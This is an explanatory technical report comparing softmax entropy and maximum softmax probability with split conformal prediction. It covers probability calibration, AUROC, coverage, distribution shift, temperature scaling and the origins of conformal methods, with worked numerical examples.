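# Split conformal prediction compared with softmax entropy and maximum softmax probability

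## What a classifier reports, and what calibration and coverage mean

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class. Anyone who acts on a classifier's answers needs to know how far to trust each one, and two simple signals can be computed from the output probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these probabilities, and the softmax entropy measures how evenly they are spread over the classes.

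Split conformal prediction runs a trained model on labelled examples that were not used in training (the calibration set). It uses the results to derive a rule that turns each new output into a set of classes, called the prediction set. The user chooses a target such as 90%, and the prediction sets then contain the true class with at least that probability on average. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data distribution, but it requires the calibration and test examples to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

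### From logits to two signals

The final layer of a neural network with K classes produces K real numbers, one per class, which practitioners call logits. A larger logit favours its class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose a four-class network outputs the logits 4.50, 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Their exponentials are about 90, 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 100, so the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding 5 to all four multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which then cancels. Because the exponential grows fast, a modest gap between two logits becomes a large ratio between two probabilities. Softmax guarantees that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1, but not that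 a class with probability 0.90 is the true one nine times in ten.

The two signals are

maximum softmax probability = max_k p_k

softmax entropy H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

With the natural logarithm the unit of entropy is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes have the same; for four classes that maximum is 1.39 nats. Three outputs will serve as running examples:

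| Output | Probabilities | Maximum softmax probability | Softmax entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| C | 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 0.27 | 1.38 |

In A, one class is clearly the most probable. In B, two classes have substantial probability, and in C, all four are almost equally probable. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses "softmax confidence" for either the maximum probability or the entropy. The term has the same meaning below, so confidence is high when the maximum is high or the entropy is low.

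The two signals put A, B and C in the same order, but they don't always agree. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, proves that they always order inputs the same way when there are two classes, but that with three or more they order some pairs of outputs differently. For example, the output (0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.16) has a higher maximum than B, which suggests less uncertainty, but also a higher entropy (1.24 nats against 1.16), which suggests more. This can happen because entropy depends on all the probabilities, while the maximum ignores how the remaining probability is spread.

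It is not always clear which signal software reports. Brom audited two commercial-style decision models, Laya and Jev, which choose among options that the caller writes. Laya returns the maximum probability in one field and 1 − H/ln K in another field named "confidence". Jev returns a rescaled maximum, (K·max − 1)/(K − 1). For output A, these three values are 0.90, 0.70 and 0.87. Of these, only the maximum probability could be read as the chance that the answer is right.

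### Level, ranking and coverage

An uncertainty signal can be good in three ways: its values can match how often the classifier is correct, it can rank inputs by how likely the classifier is to be correct, and a set built from it can contain the true class at a stated rate. A signal can do well in one of these ways and badly in another, so saying that it "works" means little without specifying which.

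Probability calibration concerns the level: it is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. Write Ŷ for the predicted class, Y for the true class and P̂ for the maximum softmax probability. Perfect probability calibration then requires

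P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration is a condition on groups of predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, so, as Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, a confidence of 0.7 is always off, by 0.3 if the prediction is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Entropy can't be read as a frequency of correct answers until someone measures what accuracy goes with a given value, such as 0.41 nats.

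The condition also involves only the top class. Lane describes two stricter versions. Class-wise probability calibration requires the probabilities for each class, considered separately, to match that class's frequency. The multiclass version requires the whole list of probabilities to match the class frequencies together. Among all inputs with output B, for example, 45% should belong to the first class, 35% to the second, and so on. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, describes two models for a self-driving car that give "no creature" the same top probability but divide the rest differently between "person" and "animal". Checking only the top class cannot distinguish the two models, although the car might need to act differently in each case.

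Expected calibration error reduces the mismatch for the top class to one number. The analyst sorts n predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with weights proportional to the number of predictions n_b in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Pavlovic works through nine predictions. Six are correct, with confidences 0.58, 0.64, 0.70, 0.78, 0.83 and 0.85, and three are wrong, with 0.51, 0.63 and 0.92. Of five equal bins, the lowest two are empty, and the others look like this:

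| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

The weighted average is 0.104. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0. The number depends on the bins. With ten bins instead of five, and 0.70 counted in the lower of the two bins it borders, the same nine predictions give 0.176. Brom adds that bins with few predictions bias the estimate upwards. Small differences in expected calibration error between two models are therefore weak evidence unless the test set is large and the bins are the same.

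The usual measure of how well confidence ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Pavlovic's nine predictions, six correct and three incorrect, form 6 × 3 = 18 such pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in all six pairs with the mistake at 0.51, in five of the six with the mistake at 0.63, and in none of the six with the mistake at 0.92. The AUROC is therefore 11/18, or 61%.

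AUROC depends only on how a signal ranks predictions. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling of the signal leaves AUROC unchanged. A signal can therefore rank predictions perfectly and still be badly calibrated. For example, suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, six correct with confidence 0.99 and four wrong with confidence 0.95. Every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one, so AUROC is 100%, and a user who accepts only answers above 0.97 makes no mistakes. But calibrated predictions with confidence 0.95 would be right 19 times in 20, and here all four are wrong. Mean confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.60, so the expected calibration error is 0.374 with all ten predictions in one bin.

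*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the maximum softmax probability a standard baseline for detecting errors. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 93%, but the wrong answers still had a mean confidence of 80%.

Conversely, a model's confidence can be well calibrated but useless for telling which answers are wrong. Pavlovic gives the example of a data set of seven cats, two dogs and a toad, and a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 every time. Its expected calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 50% because all ten confidences are tied.

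The level of a classifier's confidence scores is easier to correct after training than their order. An analyst with labelled data can rescale the scores to match observed accuracy, but a rescaling that preserves the order cannot improve it. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, lowered the expected calibration error but left the distance from a perfect ordering largely unchanged. With more than two classes, it can reorder inputs slightly, so it can have a small effect on that distance. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does change the order, reduced the distance most.

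Coverage, finally, is a property of sets. If S(X) is the set of classes returned for input X, its coverage is the probability that the set contains the true class, and the usual aim is

P(Y ∈ S(X)) ≥ 1 − α

where the error level α is the share of misses that the user accepts. An obvious way to build such sets from softmax probabilities is to add classes, most probable first, until their sum reaches 1 − α. At α = 0.10 this gives one class for output A, three for B and all four for C. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) notes that these sets have the promised coverage if the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated in the multiclass sense, and that this condition is often too strong to hold. Split conformal prediction aims at the same coverage without it.

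A procedure can have the required coverage and still be useless. For example, one that returns all four classes for a random 90% of inputs and an empty set for the rest has exactly 90% coverage. Marginal coverage is an average over all inputs and over draws of the calibration set. Conditional coverage is the coverage for a given input, group or class, and it can be much lower than the marginal coverage.

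### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or overlap in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Pearce and colleagues illustrate both with a network trained on handwritten digits. A stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 produces aleatoric uncertainty, because more training images would not settle which digit it is. A picture of clothing produces epistemic uncertainty. A single softmax output does not distinguish the two, since a nearly even output such as C could arise in either case.

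The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, stress that it depends on the setting. Two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly once a second is measured, in which case uncertainty that looked irreducible was due to missing information. Formal definitions also conflict. Suppose that all but two candidate models are ruled out, and the remaining two give opposite answers with full certainty. According to the position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between plausible models, but close to zero if it is defined by the number of models remaining. The distinction helps explain why a signal fails on some inputs,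 but it is a poor basis for calculating exactly how much of each kind of uncertainty is present.

### When the data change

Probability calibration, AUROC and coverage all depend on both the model and the data distribution, so a value measured on one distribution may not hold on another. Distribution shift is any difference between the data used for training or calibration and the data the model is later applied to, and it takes several forms.

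Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label unchanged. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on images of dogs on grass and then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label is still "dog", but the features differ from those in the training data.

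Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, while the inputs within each class stay as they were. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have flu in winter, and a classifier correctly gives flu a probability of 0.80 for a certain pattern of symptoms. The pattern must then be four times as common among flu patients as among the others. In summer, when one patient in ten has flu, the odds of flu given this pattern fall from 4:1 to 4:9, and the correct probability is 0.31. The classifier still gives 0.80, so even if it was perfectly calibrated in winter, it now greatly overestimates the probability of flu.

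Out-of-distribution inputs are of a kind absent from the training data. Tamang and colleagues, like some other authors, apply the term to any shifted data, but the narrower sense is more useful here. Their example is a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Any confidence in either label would be misplaced, and no set made from those two labels can contain the correct label.

### Two words with two meanings

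In most of the machine-learning literature, "calibration" means probability calibration. In conformal prediction, it means using held-out examples to set a cutoff for the prediction sets. *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) explicitly contrasts the two, explaining that the conformal step adjusts the cutoff and leaves the estimated probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore be as overconfident after this step as it was before. Below, the first meaning always appears in full as "probability calibration", and "calibration set" refers to the held-out examples.

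In conformal prediction, "coverage" is the rate at which prediction sets contain the right answer, but in selective classification, where a system may decline to answer, it is the share of inputs the system answers. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, reports a "guaranteed coverage" of 94.0% for a program that recognises what users ask of a digital assistant, meaning that the program handles 94.0% of requests itself, under a limit on its errors, and passes on the rest. To avoid confusion, from here on this report uses "coverage" only in the conformal sense and calls the share of inputs answered the "acceptance rate".

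## Why softmax confidence can be high when the model is wrong

A classifier can give one class a high probability even when the input belongs to none of its classes, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1 across the known classes and are rarely spread evenly. In an early demonstration from 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it images of random Gaussian noise. Its mean confidence on the noise was 91%. Most digits received even higher confidence, so confidence still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. AUROC here compares familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones, rather than correct predictions with incorrect ones.

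The pattern was similar for other inputs, including text. The last two rows below are for a program that labels the part of speech of each word in a newspaper article.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Gaussian noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Uniform noise | 83% | 99% |
| Handwritten digits | Typeface characters | 92% | 85% |
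| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

The ranking was good for most of these inputs but poor for weblogs, whose style resembles that of newspapers. An explanation of softmax confidence therefore has to show why it is high on unfamiliar inputs and why it still ranks them fairly well.

### Training rewards confidence after the labels are fitted

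Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For one example, this loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of the true class. The loss falls as p_y rises and would reach zero only at p_y = 1, which no finite logits produce. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant above 1 lowers the loss without changing any predictions. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits apart.

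On new data the network makes some mistakes, and larger logits make those mistakes more costly. Consider a two-class classifier that produces the same gap m between its logits for every input. Its confidence is 1/(1 + e^−m), and its loss is ln(1 + e^−m) when it is right and ln(1 + e^m) when it is wrong. Suppose it is right on all the training data and on 90% of new data:

| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss on training data | Loss on new data |
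|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.327 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 4.0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.418 |
| 8.0 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 |

The loss on new data is lowest at a gap of about 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. The training loss keeps falling as the gap grows beyond that. Accuracy on new data is 90% in every row, so someone who watches only accuracy would not notice the change.

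Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet, a type of deep image network, on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its probability estimates got worse even as it classified more images correctly: its loss on test images rose while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. After training, this type of network had an expected calibration error of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller design from the 1990s.

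Guo and colleagues also varied the network and its training one feature at a time. Expected calibration error was higher in networks that were deeper, wider or used batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a stable range. It fell with stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights, even beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. The weight decay result fits the explanation above, since smaller weights tend to produce smaller logits. But Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality, and their experiments don't show how much each feature contributes.

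### Far from the training data, logits can keep growing

Even without excessive training, a network's architecture can make it highly confident on inputs unlike anything in its training data. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, t), which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

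Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies for an input x multiplied by a growing factor α. The points αx lie on a ray from the origin. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many. Beyond some value of α, the ray therefore stays in one region for good. From there on, each logit is a straight line in α, for example:

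z₁ = 2α + 1

z₂ = α + 3

The gap between the two logits is α − 2. At α = 2 the two classes are tied at 0.50. At α = 5 the gap is 3 and the confidence is 0.95, and at α = 10 the gap is 8 and the confidence is 0.9997. This confidence comes from extending two straight lines, so it can be high even without support from the training data. As confidence approaches 1, softmax entropy approaches 0, so entropy fails in the same way.

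The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no region gives two classes exactly the same slopes, which is very unlikely in a trained network. Dividing all logits by a constant only raises the α at which confidence becomes high. With a divisor of 10, the confidence at α = 10 drops to 0.69, but at α = 100 it is again above 0.9999. The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to the training examples, approach equal probabilities for all classes far from the data.

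Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. In an experiment, they multiplied images of random noise by the smallest factor that raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. After the researchers forced the values back into that range, both networks still had confidence above 95% on more than 98% of the images. Very high confidence is therefore possible within the permitted range, although a search produced these images and a camera would not.

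The same researchers tried to fix this by adding noise images to the training data and penalising the highest confidence they could find near each one. For a CIFAR-10 network, this reduced the mean confidence on pictures of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without reducing accuracy. But it did little for unfamiliar images that look much more like the training data, such as photographs from CIFAR-100, where mean confidence stayed at 0.76.

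### Unfamiliar inputs can share features with known classes

The final layer of a network computes the logits from features, which are numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a typical member of a known class, it receives the same logits and the same high confidence. No signal computed from those features can distinguish the two inputs. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, a network trained on pictures of clothing confused digits with ankle boots.

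To measure how much this overlap matters, they trained networks on each of five image collections and tested how well softmax entropy could identify images from the other four. The average AUROC was 88.4%, slightly above the 87.7% for maximum softmax probability. When they replaced entropy with density, a measure of how common an input's features are in the training data, the average rose to 92.6%. They attribute this 4.2-point gain mainly to inputs that have unusual features but still get confident softmax predictions, as in the ray example, and the remaining 7.4 points below 100% to overlap.

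On this account, overlap causes more of the failures than extrapolation, contrary to what plots of simple two-dimensional examples suggest. But this division assumes that the density estimate is accurate, because any error in it is counted as overlap. Their shares also vary between datasets. For the network trained on clothing, extrapolation accounted for a loss of 9.7 points and overlap for 1.5. For the one trained on CIFAR-100, the losses were 2.0 and 17.5 points.

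Despite these failures, softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar images better than guessing. Pearce and colleagues collected published results with AUROCs from 75% to 99%, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods designed specifically to capture uncertainty typically added only 1 to 5 points. These results contradict the common criticism that softmax confidence contains no information about epistemic uncertainty.

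They give two reasons for this, which are easiest to see by writing the logit of class k in terms of lengths and angles:

z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_k

Here h is the feature vector, w_k is the final-layer weight vector for class k, and θ_k is the angle between them. If the weight vectors have equal lengths, confidence is high only when h is long and points much more towards one class's weight vector than towards the others.

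One reason is that training spaces the weight vectors almost evenly. With three classes, the ideal angle between each pair is 120 degrees. Each class's features cluster around its weight vector, which leaves a large space between the clusters where confidence is lower than for nearly all training data. To test whether the spacing matters, the researchers fixed the final layer in several arrangements and trained the other layers to distinguish three digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% every time, but only the evenly spaced arrangement and the one produced by training were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

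The other reason is that the earlier layers filter for features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image usually has few of these features or has them in unusual combinations, so h is shorter or points between the classes. Both tend to lower the confidence. The researchers illustrated this filtering with a network trained on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels. They gave it about 100 million random patterns, and the ones it classified with the highest confidence all contained digit-like shapes.

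This is consistent with the theorem about rays, because the two results concern different inputs. Multiplying an input by a large factor lengthens h, which raises the confidence. A photograph of an unfamiliar object is not a magnified version of a familiar one, so its features need not grow in this way. The evidence from Pearce and colleagues is limited, because they used unrelated image collections whose classes overlap little, did not test images designed to fool the network, and did not examine whether the probabilities match the frequency of correct answers. The ranking can be much worse when new data differ only subtly from the training data, as the AUROC of 61% for weblogs shows.

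### Low confidence does not identify the kind of uncertainty

When a training set contains ambiguous images, a well-trained network should give them low confidence. This makes unfamiliar images harder to detect by their low confidence. If many ordinary digits could be either a 1 or a 7, for example, a threshold strict enough to reject most pictures of clothing will also reject many of those digits. Softmax confidence may therefore be a weaker signal of epistemic uncertainty because it is a good signal of aleatoric uncertainty.

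*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by varying the amount of training data, which should affect only epistemic uncertainty. The researchers trained networks on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a digit dataset with many ambiguous images. As the training sets grew, the average density of the test images' features rose, as expected if epistemic uncertainty was falling. But the average softmax entropy stayed about the same, so entropy behaved like a measure of aleatoric uncertainty.

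That result is an average over familiar test images, so it does not show that entropy ignores unfamiliar ones. Pearce and colleagues point out that the study focused on tasks with high aleatoric uncertainty, whereas their own data had little, which helps explain the difference in emphasis. Density is not a replacement for softmax either. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, class probabilities derived from the density model were less accurate than ordinary softmax probabilities and had a much higher expected calibration error. It therefore makes sense to compute both signals when a system must distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

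### Temperature scaling

If a network's logits are too far apart on average, the simplest remedy is temperature scaling, which divides them all by the same positive constant T, the temperature:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / [exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)]

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and one below 1 concentrates it. With T = 2, the probabilities in output A change from 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to 0.65, 0.17, 0.12 and 0.07, and the entropy rises from 0.41 to 1.02 nats. Temperature never changes the order of the classes within an output, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

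An analyst chooses T by minimising the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training, with the network's weights fixed. The two-class classifier above, with a logit gap of 4 and an accuracy of 90%, needs a temperature of about 1.8, which reduces the gap to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90. The calculation takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to find.

Guo and colleagues found that dividing all the logits by a single number reduced the expected calibration error of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 5.5% to 1.9%. More flexible methods were often no better. One gives each class its own scaling factor, but the factors came out nearly equal. Another, which fits a full matrix of weights, raised the CIFAR-100 error to 25.5% because it overfitted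 the small set of held-out examples. The main defect in these networks was therefore that their logits were too large overall, as expected from the account of cross-entropy training.

The method also depends on the labels used to fit the temperature. Data sets usually record a single class for each example, even when people disagree about the answer. Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared temperatures fitted to single labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of annotators' answers. Fitting to the full spread gave temperatures about 1.3 times as high for photographs, and roughly 2 to 3.5 times as high for a language task on which people often disagree. The higher temperatures lowered (improved) the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the annotators' answers, by 0.003 on average for photographs and by 0.079 for language.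 The comparison favours the higher temperatures, since Dogah fitted them to the same score and the same kind of examples as in the test. It still shows that a temperature can suit the recorded labels while leaving the model too confident about questions that have no single answer.

### Why a fitted temperature may not suit other data

Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so two inputs with the same logits always receive the same confidence, whatever data they come from. Suppose the two-class classifier meets new data on which its logit gap is still 4 but its accuracy is only 70%. With the old temperature of 1.8, its confidence remains 0.90. Lowering the confidence to 0.70 would take a temperature of about 4.7, but the usual method of finding that temperature requires labels from the new data.

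A shift does not always have this effect. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the exact condition under which probability calibration is as good after covariate shift as before. At every level of confidence, the inputs that receive that confidence must have the same average true probability of being classified correctly in the old and new data. The two sets of inputs may otherwise differ greatly.

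Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.75 to every prediction for two types of patient, but is right for 90% of the first type and 60% of the second. If the two types are equally common, its overall accuracy is 75%, which matches its confidence. At another hospital, where 90% of patients are of the second type, accuracy is only 63%, although the confidence is still 0.75. If the model were right for 75% of each type, its accuracy would be 75% at both hospitals. Calibration therefore survives a change in the mix of patients when confidence matches the true probability of being right for each type, but users rarely know the true probabilities needed to check this.

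In practice, distribution shifts have often made accuracy and calibration worse. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared plain softmax networks with temperature scaling, ensembles (which average the outputs of several separately trained networks) and several other methods. The study tested them on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the distortions grew. With temperature scaling, expected calibration error was low under mild distortion but rose considerably under stronger distortion. Temperature scaling still improved on plain softmax for these images, though less than ensembles did.

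For another task, Ovadia and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on advertisements, then replaced a growing share of the input values with random ones. The model with temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than the one without it. Ensembles performed best on most tasks, and five networks gave most of the benefit. These results show that a good score on familiar data is weak evidence of good performance on shifted data, but they come from networks that are now old.

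### How far overconfidence still holds

Most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident, but not all image models are. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were underconfident on familiar data, meaning they were right more often than their confidence suggested. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer, an older model, had an accuracy of 81.8% and a calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the calibration error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so ConvNeXt's larger error was easy to correct on familiar data.

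The newer models also responded differently to distribution shift. On ImageNet-V2, a set of photographs collected later with the same procedure as ImageNet, their expected calibration error was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet, while that of the older models was 0.016 to 0.051 higher. The newer models were no more accurate on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the models, which made the older ones more overconfident but offset part of the newer ones' initial underconfidence. A drop in calibration error therefore doesn't show that a model performs well under a shift.

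This also explains how temperature scaling can make calibration worse. Suppose a two-class model has a confidence of 0.80 but is right 90% of the time on familiar data. A temperature of about 0.63 corrects this by raising its confidence to 0.90. If a shift then lowers its accuracy to 80% and leaves the logits unchanged, the original confidence would be right and the scaled one is 0.10 too high. Hekler and colleagues found such a reversal in EVA on distorted images. Temperature scaling increased its expected calibration error, compared with no scaling, by 0.018 at the second-highest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the highest. More elaborate rescaling methods also worsened its calibration at these levels.

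New architectures are not always underconfident, however. The researchers adapted several of the models to four kinds of medical image. In a test with distorted pictures of skin lesions, calibration error rose with classification error again, even for ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suggest that the behaviour on ImageNet came from extensive training on similar photographs, but they did not run experiments to separate the effects of architecture, training data and training method. Anyone using a model for a new purpose therefore has to measure whether it is overconfident or underconfident there.

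*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on what improves probability calibration. The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of medical scanner, a different method of staining tissue, or a new location for wildlife cameras. Models that started from foundation models (large networks already trained on broad collections of data) had better probability calibration than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A further test indicated that the earlier training was responsible, not the models' size. Averaging the outputs of three models also helped, and doing so with models that started from foundation models gave the best results overall.

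For single models, including some unrelated images when fitting the temperature also improved probability calibration under shift. These were photographs of textures, equal in number to about 10% of the held-out examples. They helped even on medical tasks, where the textures were unrelated to the real inputs. Ordinary temperature scaling with these extra images worked at least as well as a recent method that uses energy, another quantity computed from the logits. For ensembles, however, the extra images often made results worse. Fitting a temperature for each member on ordinary data and then averaging the outputs worked better.

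Changes to training can also limit confidence directly. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower value. With ten classes and the setting that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the target is 0.955 for the true class and 0.005 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest at a logit gap of about 5.3, and a larger gap increases it. Entropy regularisation also limits confidence, by rewarding more even outputs. Among models trained from scratch and left unscaled, combining the two gave the lowest expected calibration error under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

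However, on several tasks, the methods that reduced calibration error most under shift increased it on familiar data. This may be because they lower confidence on all inputs, including those where high confidence is justified. The choice of method therefore depends on how much new data is likely to differ from the data available for fitting, and developers often have to choose before seeing any of it.

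## How split conformal prediction builds a prediction set

Split conformal prediction uses the calibration set to find a probability cutoff that the true class rarely falls below. The prediction set for a new input contains every class whose probability is at least that cutoff. If a classifier often gives the true class a low probability, the cutoff is low and the sets are large.

### Origins

The method grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, on how far to trust individual predictions. In a 1996 lecture, now available as *Machine Learning* (2025), Alexander Gammerman discussed transduction, predicting a particular new example directly from past examples without first forming a general rule. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) gave a transductive algorithm for two classes.

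The algorithm relied on the support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a boundary. Only some of the training examples, called support vectors, determine where the boundary lies. The algorithm added the new input to the training data twice, once with each label, and fitted the machine each time. With the wrong label, the new example tends to lie among examples of the other class and so becomes a support vector. Suppose there are 800 training examples and one new one, and 80 of the 801 are support vectors, including the new one. If the new example were like the rest, it would be a support vector only about 10% of the time. The algorithm would therefore reject the label and give the other one a confidence of 90%.

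Gammerman and colleagues tested this procedure on 100 handwritten digits, each a 2 or a 7. Choosing the label with the higher confidence led to five mistakes and one tie, while an ordinary support vector machine made one mistake. They therefore kept the support vector machine's predictions and used the new procedure only to attach a confidence to each. They also noted that their argument requires only exchangeability, which is a weaker assumption than the usual one of independent examples from one distribution.

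The earlier procedure had to start from scratch for every new input. Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues (2002), in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*, avoided this by fitting the model once and measuring its errors on separate examples, a method now known as split conformal prediction. According to Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in December 2003 while writing *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* with Vovk. That book, by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, appeared in 2005 and set out the mathematical framework.

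### Full and split conformal prediction

A cutoff based on the probabilities the model gives to the true classes of its own training examples would be too strict, because training has pushed those probabilities up. The true class of a new input will usually get a lower probability, so the prediction sets would leave it out too often.

Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, solves this by training on the new input as well. Since its label is unknown, the procedure tries every candidate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give these steps for n training examples and an error level α:

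1. Add the new input to the training data with a candidate label y.
2. Fit the model to all n + 1 examples.
3. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that is larger when its label fits its input worse.
4. Keep y if the new example's score is no higher than the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the other n scores. The brackets mean rounding up.
5. Repeat for every other label.

When the candidate label y is the true label, the model has treated the new example exactly like the others, so the scores are comparable. The coverage guarantee depends only on the fit with the true label, but the procedure has to fit the model with every candidate label because the true one is unknown.

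Each new input therefore requires one fit per class. With four classes, 1,000 inputs require 4,000 fits. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a single photograph would require 1,000. Shortcuts exist for some simple models, but not for large neural networks in general. The scores also must not depend on the order of the training examples.

Split conformal prediction fits the model once and computes the scores on a separate calibration set. It works with any trained model and needs only one run of the model for each new input. However, the calibration examples can't be used for training. Someone with 1,000 labelled examples might use 500 for training and 500 for calibration. A model trained on 500 examples will usually be less accurate than one trained on 1,000, which makes the prediction sets larger.

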